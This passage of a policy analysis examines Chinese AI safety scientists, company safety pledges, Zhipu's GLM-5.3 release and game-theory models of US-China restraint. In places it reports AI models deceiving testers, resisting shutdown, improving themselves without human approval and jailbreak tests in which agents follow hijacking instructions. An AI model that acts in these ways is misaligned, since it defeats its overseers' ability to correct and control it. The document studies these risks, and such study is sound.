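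Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT are among the experts listed on CnAISDA's website. Fu Ying has been the network's main public spokesperson, although Singer and colleagues did not find her on the site, which was only in English. They also found no separate staff, research team or budget for the network. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. Some CnAISDA members test AI models, but the network itself was not doing so when Singer and colleagues studied it.

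They also noticed that "safety" comes first in the English name and "development" first in the Chinese, and suggested that the English order might be meant to stress safety to foreigners. But Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the English report published the day after the launch, put development first. The organisers may not have settled on a translation.

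CnAISDA's relationship to the government is unclear. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led an official delegation to Paris, but Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes the delegation as low-key and attributes the new association to research institutions. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the first official to confirm this in public. He did so in July 2025, a month after Singer and colleagues suggested that the agency might be the network's sponsor. His remark is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't prove it, and "support" could mean anything from funding to permission.

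The state gave the scientists a body, CnAISDA, that could speak for China abroad, but it gave them no power over Chinese developers. Some observers had expected the Third Plenum's oversight system to produce an institute that would test models in China. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". This suggests the scientists succeeded where their aims matched the government's wish to take part in international meetings.

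CnAISDA had moved somewhat towards domestic work by July 2026, when it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai. Yao presented his team's latest work on automated testing of frontier models, and Xue discussed how to assess AI capabilities nationally. Tsinghua University reported more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies, but mentioned no Chinese officials.

### Tracing the demand for human control

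The history of the demand for human control is a useful test of who influenced whom.

| Date | Scientists | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Xue chairs the expert committee that asks for AI to be always under human control | The science ministry's committee publishes the text |
| July 2023 | Zeng warns the UN Security Council about extinction | China's ambassador tells the same meeting that people must be able to stop AI |
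| 20 October 2023 | | Xi's initiative asks for AI to remain under human control |
| 31 October 2023 | The first IDAIS statement warns that AI may escape human control | |
| March 2024 | The Beijing statement proposes five red lines | |
| September 2024 | | Framework 1.0 includes loss of control as a future risk |
| July 2025 | The Shanghai statement describes deception by current systems | Premier Li Qiang says humanity should always control AI |
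| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive testers or resist shutdown |

The IDAIS statements can't be the source of the official phrase, because Xi's initiative came out eleven days before the first of them. Xue's committee is a more plausible source. But Chinese leaders had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for years. Sheehan writes that they seem mainly to have meant national control over the technology. After ChatGPT appeared, officials could have extended that idea to keeping the AI systems themselves under control, without academics' advice.

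The later dates seem to fit better with the scientists having influenced Beijing. The scientists warned about deceptive models in July 2025, and TC260 described similar behaviour 14 months later. But both could have learned of it from the same experiments, because Chinese officials follow foreign research closely. For example, ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, featured a 2025 report on AI security by four authors from CAICT, the ministries of industry and public security, and an industry alliance. They cited a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

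Events can also change policy without scientists' help. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, several Chinese agencies issued warnings, set up standards for agents and examined the cloud platforms that ran them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Someone who looked only at the dates might credit these measures to the IDAIS warnings about autonomous systems, although the agencies were responding to OpenClaw's popularity.

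Red lines are a better test of the scientists' influence, because fewer people were asking for them. The demand spread after March 2024. CnAISDA called for scientific consensus on risks and red lines in its founding document, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with red lines for self-replication and strategic deception. But several of CnAISDA's leaders signed the Beijing statement, and researchers from the laboratory signed later ones. No ministry has turned the five red lines into prohibitions. The scientists' influence is easier to find in the institutions where they work than in those that could enforce a ban.

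Ideas also move from Chinese policy circles into the joint statements. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a report, with Xue as lead drafter, that called AI safety a global public good. Two months later the Venice signatories, including Xue, used the same phrase. Premier Li told the 2025 Shanghai conference that AI should be an international public good, but he meant AI itself rather than AI safety, and wanted poorer countries to share in it. Because similar phrases can support different policies, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

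Officials may talk about loss of control mainly for foreign audiences, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that version 2.0 of the Framework was mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 published an English translation and linked the project to Xi's global initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But it released the Framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

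This counts against the idea that official concern is only for show. It doesn't prove that the IDAIS signatories caused the concern, because many others, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the Framework. To separate the signatories' influence from everyone else's, a researcher would need successive drafts, meeting minutes or an official willing to explain why a passage changed.

### Whom the signatures leave out

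People who sign warnings about AI usually already worry about it. China Brief's *Survey* covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, a month after the Beijing red lines. It found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, while only 7.5% believed the harms could outweigh the benefits. Students aren't senior researchers, and someone can expect AI to help society overall while fearing a small chance of catastrophe. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a few professors at the same universities as a sample of Chinese opinion.

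Limits on public dissent make the signatures even harder to interpret. Yao can warn in Shanghai about human extinction, but calling the Party's plan to spread AI through the economy reckless would be much riskier for him. If he has never publicly criticized the plan, he may agree with it, or he may prefer to raise his doubts in private. Some scientists who don't sign may share Yao's fears but lack the protection he has as a famous scientist whom Xi has praised.

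The scientists also compete with more powerful institutions for the leadership's attention. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* of US-China AI talks names the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency, the military, and the ministries of industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security. Each can object that a safety rule would weaken something it is responsible for, such as growth, secrecy or military strength. Company heads also have access to the leadership. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the release of the company's R1 model in January 2025.

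*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as moving between promoting growth and tightening control. It links the shifts to how China's leaders see the country's technology and economy relative to those of other countries. On this account, leaders listen more to the scientists when they feel secure enough to worry about something besides falling behind. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

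The scientists seem to have more influence over which dangers officials discuss than over what officials require of developers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. *AI Safety in China #23* reported that China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, and that a new standard on emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Even the evidence that the scientists influence what officials discuss is circumstantial. It is strongest for Xue, who advises the government directly.

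### American signatories have no authority either

Supporters of the dialogues can fairly reply that American scientists don't control Washington. Stuart Russell has helped lead IDAIS since it began, but his signature was a poor guide to American policy, since the US refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could not stop Trump from attacking calls for a slowdown. Even a sympathetic American official might struggle to act on a scientist's advice because, according to Asia Society, no single US institution is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or talks with rivals about reducing risk.

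The reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses only the Chinese signatures, but it doesn't make those signatures better evidence of what Beijing will do. American scientists can attack their government's AI policy in public, so a Chinese official can learn from the press where Russell and Trump disagree. American officials can't easily find out where Yao and Xi disagree, so they have to judge Beijing's position from what it requires of Chinese companies.

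## What Chinese AI companies do about the risks

Chinese rules require developers to remove unlawful content that their models produce, retrain the models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. These rules date from 2023 and are not tied to catastrophic failures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Chinese companies therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to test a model for weapons knowledge or deception, and what to do about a bad result.

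### Two sets of pledges

Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what level it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

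The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still hadn't published a framework by June 2026. Mistral, a French developer that had also signed, hadn't either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all signed and published theirs. Without a framework, Zhipu has no public threshold for which models are too dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise to hold them back.

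The second pledge covers more of the Chinese industry. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The July 2025 version includes commitments to prepare emergency procedures, make clear who is responsible in an incident, and tell the public about a model's limits and potential risks.

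DeepSeek's name matters here because no one from the company has appeared on a confirmed IDAIS list. But the clauses on incidents and transparency don't say when a company must withhold a model or who would check whether it kept its promises. One expert who graded companies for the index dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Chinese companies may have made fewer voluntary promises because they expect the government to tell them what to do. The Future of Life Institute points out that even draft rules and voluntary standards influence them, since they want to stay on good terms with regulators. Expecting government direction is a fair defence where a rule exists or is coming. But on loss of control, Beijing has so far given companies mainly general guidance, and the index describes waiting for the government as "complete passivity".

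### How outsiders score the companies

For the index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A counted as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table leaves out two areas, governance and information sharing.

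| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
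| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies scored well below the three leaders, though Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI. All three Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests. They failed that section because the graders found little or nothing to assess. They also failed on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, as did two American companies.

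A low grade can mean that a company does little or that it publishes little, and the index doesn't always show which. Zhipu answered the survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, nor did xAI or Mistral. Zhipu reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around safeguards. This work is useful, but it isn't a plan for handling a model that deceives its testers. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu was developing an existential-risk plan. Six months later, the company received a failing grade in that area, and its overall grade had fallen from D to D-.

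The institute is also a campaigner and organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence. It counts a company's support for that statement as one of the 37 indicators, so the signature of Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, may have slightly raised the company's score. Two of the seven graders, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, have signed IDAIS statements, and Zeng is one of the leading Chinese signatories. Individual grades are confidential, but the panel as a whole found that no Chinese company came close to doing enough.

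Testing models directly provides evidence about companies that publish little. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Beijing has reason to suspect the center's motives, since the Commerce Department, which houses the center, also runs the export controls. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so Chinese researchers could repeat the tests.

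Chinese institutions also test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework sorts results into green, yellow and red zones. When the laboratory tested Chinese and American models in mid-2025, it placed none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform that compares what a model can do in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control with how well its safeguards hold. The platform's first report described rising risk scores over the previous year. Neither organisation can stop a company from releasing a model, and their 2025 results predate the Chinese model that has since caused the most concern.

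### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. During that time it would test the model, strengthen its safeguards, and give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of writing working exploits. Zhipu also claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

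Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the later stages of training. This can't have been a complete surprise, since the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks, according to Axios. Mint reported that Zhipu claimed in August to have matched Anthropic's Mythos, as Beijing had wanted.

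The delay is the best public evidence that a Chinese company will hold back a finished model because of its dangers. It also resembles what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin asked for in London four months earlier, since trusted defenders got the model before everyone else. But the London signatories wanted governments and developers to set a threshold together, and wanted test results to determine whether a model was released at all. Zhipu chose its own threshold and announced the length of the delay before it had the results.

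Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said that users could run the model themselves, alter it and use it commercially, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that wanted to offer the model to others as a service would need a security review. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, describes the licence as the standard MIT one, which contains no such condition. The difference would matter to a large cloud company but would have little effect on a criminal gang, which would be under the revenue limit and would probably ignore the licence anyway.

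### Why open weights matter for an agreement

Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair safeguards, and a government can order it to cut off access. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 in June, within days of its release. Beijing could not cut off access to GLM-5.3 now, even if Zhipu cooperated fully. If the two governments want to control dangerous open-weight models, they will have to act before release.

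OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking, and this restriction has no end date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. He has a commercial reason to object to a free competitor, but his concern is the same as the scientists'. In the week of Zhipu's announcement, Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

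In its defence, Zhipu argues that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and needs an open shield. It offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and Hugging Face had already found an earlier GLM model useful after the July break-in. Keeping weights private doesn't make a developer safe either, since OpenAI itself was running the closed models behind that break-in.

### "Fully self-training"

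Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and the call to ban superintelligence in 2025. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a "Touch High" plan that puts research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of short-term profit. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, lists the plan's four technical priorities as long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". In this account, self-training is a research goal, not a feature of the company's next model. Mint reported that the plan would run for two years and that Zhipu would invest in systems that can improve themselves.

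Under the red line Zhang signed, no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval and assistance. If Zhipu's engineers choose the training goals, prepare the data and approve each run, the model has both, even if it writes practice problems and marks its own answers. If the engineers only start the process and watch, the model has their approval but not their assistance, which violates the red line. TechNode's summary of the letter doesn't specify which Tang meant. Taken literally, "fully" suggests the second, so Zhipu seems to be working towards a system that would violate the red line its chief executive signed.

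The letter is easier to reconcile with the superintelligence statement. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intellect, a lower threshold than superintelligence. The statement also calls for a prohibition and doesn't ask signatories to stop on their own before one exists. Zhang can consistently want a ban that applies to everyone and keep building until it comes. Still, Tang wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", and self-improving AI is one of the most likely routes to the systems Zhang wants banned.

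It would be wrong to accuse the company of breaking a promise, though, because Tang did not sign the Beijing red lines, and the Global Call, which Zhipu signed as an organisation, does not define its red lines. Zhang's signatures are poor evidence that Zhipu will hold back on its own, and somewhat better evidence that it would accept a limit that also bound its competitors.

The safety part of the plan also deserves to be taken seriously. TechNode reported that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model reaches its decisions. Mint put the planned spending on this in the billions of dollars. Such research could reveal whether a self-training model had learned to deceive its developers. Some of the institute's graders doubt that it would be enough, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it, as one wrote of the same approach at American companies.

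### The same standard for American companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to a dangerous threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic used to promise to pause unilaterally but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor has weaker ones, and its leaders can overrule its safety advisers. It also has no written duty to tell any outside body when tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk.

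Russell, whose comments the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, said companies across the industry were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Only a company that has published a commitment can be shown to have abandoned it, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have published no thresholds. Criticising only the American retreat would therefore reward the Chinese companies for not publishing any.

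The graders also described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which is roughly what Tang wants Zhipu to do. In June both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. That is close to the position of Zhang Peng, who supports a general ban while his company keeps going, so a charge that his signature is hypocritical would apply equally to their endorsements.

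American companies publish more test results than Chinese ones, and the three leading American companies have arranged outside testing, although the graders found almost no fully independent review. A Chinese official could use that material to judge what Anthropic thinks its models can do, while an American official trying to judge DeepSeek would mostly have to test the model after its release.

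### What engineers told journalists

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, Wall Street Journal reporters asked people at China's leading laboratories about the dangers of AI. Some said that an existential threat seemed remote because the technology was still at an early stage. Researchers also said they were months or more behind the American laboratories. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of assessing how their work affects society.

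This reporting covers an unknown number of unnamed engineers, and others in the industry think differently. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, for example, expects AI to take over his own work and doesn't seem to think very powerful systems are far away. But the view is plausible, and it would help explain why Chinese companies test so little for loss of control, since an engineer who thinks only the leader can build a dangerous system has no reason to slow down while behind.

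GLM-5.3 is evidence against that reasoning. Zhipu considers itself behind, but by its own figures the model beat the American ones on a major hacking test, and the company was surprised by how quickly the ability appeared. A developer can be behind overall and still develop a particular dangerous ability at about the same time as the leader. It may also be less prepared, because its engineers expected someone else to get there first.

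## Whether two rivals can both hold back

Governments can get stuck in the same position as Zhang Peng and the American companies that would pause only if their rivals did. Each government might prefer that both countries hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps explain when this happens and what might change it.

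### Two countries, two choices

Suppose the US and China each choose between holding back on the most dangerous AI development and racing ahead, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 for its technological and military lead, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets only 1, because they spend heavily and neither pulls far ahead. These numbers are only illustrative.

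Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 20, even one that had held back. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is p if one country races, q if both do, and zero if neither does. The expected loss, 20 times that chance, is subtracted from each country's benefit.

| | Before the risk | Low risk (p = 2%, q = 2.4%) | High risk (p = 10%, q = 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
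| One races: the racer gets | 4 | 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| One races: the other gets | 0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 each | 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 each |

At low risk, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice for each. If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 3.6 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 0.52 by racing and −0.4 by holding back. China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 0.52 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

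At high risk, the US has no reason to race if China holds back, because racing would give it a payoff of 2 instead of 3. But if China races, the US still prefers to race, since −1.4 is better than −2. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race, because neither can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. If the US thinks China will hold back with probability s, its expected payoff is 3s − 2(1 − s) from holding back and 2s − 1.4(1 − s) from racing. Holding back is better when s is above 37.5%, so each government needs some confidence that the other will hold back but doesn't need to be sure.

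One game becomes the other at p = 5%, where the expected loss of 1 cancels the extra point from racing alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses a similar model to show how much the risk threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. Mutual restraint is stable at risks above 10% if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and above 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

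*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, finds the same two games in a more general model. One of two countries will develop AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which a country compares with the shared harm from dangerous development. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so restraint is stable only if the harm is greater than 1.6. A smaller advantage from winning can therefore make restraint stable, as can a greater fear of disaster.

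### If cheating might come to light

Even at low risk, an agreement can last if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Suppose both countries have promised to hold back and the US secretly races. It gets 3.6 if China doesn't notice, but only 0.52 if China notices and races too. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 3.6(1 − d) + 0.52d, or 3.6 − 3.08d, while keeping the promise is worth 3. The US therefore does better by keeping its promise if the chance of detection is more than about 20%. China's threat to race is believable because, once the US is racing, China does better by racing too.

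The threshold is this low only if China notices early enough to cancel the whole advantage. If the US had already secured half of it by then, detection would leave the US with 2.06, midway between 3.6 and 0.52. The chance of detection would then have to be above 39%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model restraint between two AI companies and think the model might also apply to the US and China. When a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In the RAND report, the two countries choose whether to hold back in every round until AGI arrives, and fear of retaliation restrains them most when they expect many more rounds. Promises would therefore be hardest to keep when both sides thought AGI was near, which is also when the scientists would most want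 them kept.

### Does greater danger stop a race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger won't stop a race that has already begun. The illustrative model shows why. If the US is certain that China will race, its payoff is 1 − 20q from racing and 0 − 20p from holding back. If a second racer adds no danger, q equals p, so racing is better by one point however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan therefore expects that even "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, would not slow the race.

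Tan's argument depends on the winner taking almost everything and on each side assuming the other will race regardless. The RAND model covers countries that can still choose whether to start racing. Washington and Beijing fall between these cases, because their companies are already racing but could still stop before building anything close to superintelligence. If each government believed the other might stop, the losses would no longer cancel out, so an agreement could help just by changing what each expects the other to do.

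Tan also suggests sharing the winner's gains. At low risk, if a country that raced alone had to give one of its 4 points to the other, it would get 2.6, less than the 3 from holding back. The country that held back would get 0.6, slightly more than the 0.52 from racing too. Each country would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. But it is hard to see who could make a country with a decisive military lead share its gains.

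### What the model leaves out

The two countries in the model can only race or hold back, but real governments can also steal or attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If China can steal the models, the US can't keep its lead. If China can't steal them and expects the US lead to leave it unable to deter an attack, it might bomb or hack American data centres before the project is finished. Both possibilities make racing alone worth less than 4, but they also make holding back riskier for a government that fears its rival has a secret project.

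A government could also prepare for the worst without trying to win. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the US to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. In the illustrative model, better defences would reduce the loss of 20, but this would also give the countries less reason to hold back. At p = 10%, cutting the loss to 8 makes racing alone worth 3.2, more than the 3 from holding back, so the trust game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Defences that also protected a country from its rival's AI would help offset this by making it less harmful to fall behind.

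The model also treats each country as one decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers and AI policy researchers, notes that an American government facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. AI companies have their own payoffs, and a third country could race while the United States and China held back.

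### What the two capitals believe

Neither government is publicly known to have estimated p. The forum post reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk each put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If Trump and Xi shared Amodei's estimate and expected a loss of 20, they would be in the trust game. But Trump says others exaggerate the dangers, and Chinese officials who warn about loss of control still put catching up first.

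Convincing one government isn't enough. Suppose the US believes the high-risk numbers and China believes the low-risk ones. China races whatever the US does. Knowing this, the US expects −1.4 from racing and −2 from holding back, so it races too. If q stays at 1.2 times p, the US would hold back alone only if it estimated p at above 25%. Scientists who persuaded only Washington or only Beijing might therefore not change what either government does. Each government also has to know that the other is convinced, which is one reason for them to compare test results and incident reports.

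Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that this makes a moratorium more plausible. Most of their evidence is Western, including American opinion polls and Biden's now-rescinded executive order, and shows little about Beijing. TC260's recent guidance and the *Qiushi* article are better evidence of growing concern there, but neither contains even a rough estimate.

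The two sides may not think they are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Mint reports that Xi thinks AI will decide whether China can compete globally, but he could have factories and exports in mind as much as superintelligence. If so, American officials may overestimate how strongly Beijing is tempted to race alone. Chinese companies' plans make it hard to rely on this, though. Besides Zhipu's plan for self-improving systems, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

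### How far behind are Chinese models?

The model also assumes two equal rivals. The best recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and most of the strongest closed models are American.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had been behind by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. The margins of error overlap, so the exact gap between any two models is uncertain.

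Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking ability in July. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, including one for GLM-5.3.

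| Measurement | Published in 2026 | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | July | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's range was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and then fell, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The October hacking result came from a different test, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again after July. The general gap may also be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. But private testers often run Chinese models through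 outside companies, whose versions may perform worse and so exaggerate the gap.

None of these figures measures the whole gap between the two countries. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, while OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models. The tests also leave out unreleased models, the number of chips each country has, and how well its armed forces use AI. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. The evidence supports a US lead of several months in released models. The US lead in chips, which export controls aim to preserve, may matter more in a long race.

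### Who gains from a slowdown?

Whether both countries can hold back depends on how they slow down. Suppose the US is seven months ahead and both agree to stop at today's American level. This would favour China, which could keep going until it reached that level, in about seven months at its present pace, and the American lead would disappear. If both instead agreed to halve their speed, the US would benefit, because the distance between them would stay the same but China would need 14 months to cover it.

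This helps explain why Americans who imagine a cap on AI capabilities fear it would let China catch up, while Chinese officials who imagine a limit on the pace of development fear it would keep China in second place. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who think government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established AI companies, a complaint that Americans can make as easily as Chinese people can.

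Either design would give both countries more time for safety research, but the leading country might value that time more, since its laboratories are likely to encounter the most dangerous AI behaviour first. Chinese engineers who consider the threat remote would see a slowdown as giving up growth now to avoid a danger that American companies are creating.

Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that being behind does make a country less willing to stop. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. With a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

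- If the rivals are equal, both will accept a joint pause once a catastrophe would cost about 0.8 times what a safe win is worth.
- If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it will accept a joint pause at any cost, but its rival won't until the cost is about 1.8 times the value of a safe win.
- Between about 0.3 and 1.8 times, the leader pauses even if its rival doesn't, and the rival races to catch up.

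The rival is more reckless in this model partly because only the winner's safety matters. A country that will probably lose is unlikely to cause the catastrophe, so it has less reason to be careful. The paper has not been peer reviewed and its numbers depend on its assumptions. But the numbers are a problem for Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible", because a large lead makes it easier for the US to slow down alone but harder to get China to join.

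Fudenberg and Koh's results are more hopeful. When the danger is great enough, there is a stable pattern in which the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then both pause. China's refusal to slow down now would therefore not rule out restraint later. But they assume that the danger depends only on the most capable developer, so a follower adds none while catching up. That doesn't hold for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which criminals can download even though it trails the best American models.

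### An easier basis for agreement

Cooperating against non-state attackers avoids much of this problem because many of the measures don't slow anyone down. A country that refused to screen orders for synthetic DNA would gain no lead in AI and would make it easier for a terrorist to obtain a pathogen that could reach its own cities. Warning each other about criminals' methods brings similar benefits without affecting who is ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for the rivals to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

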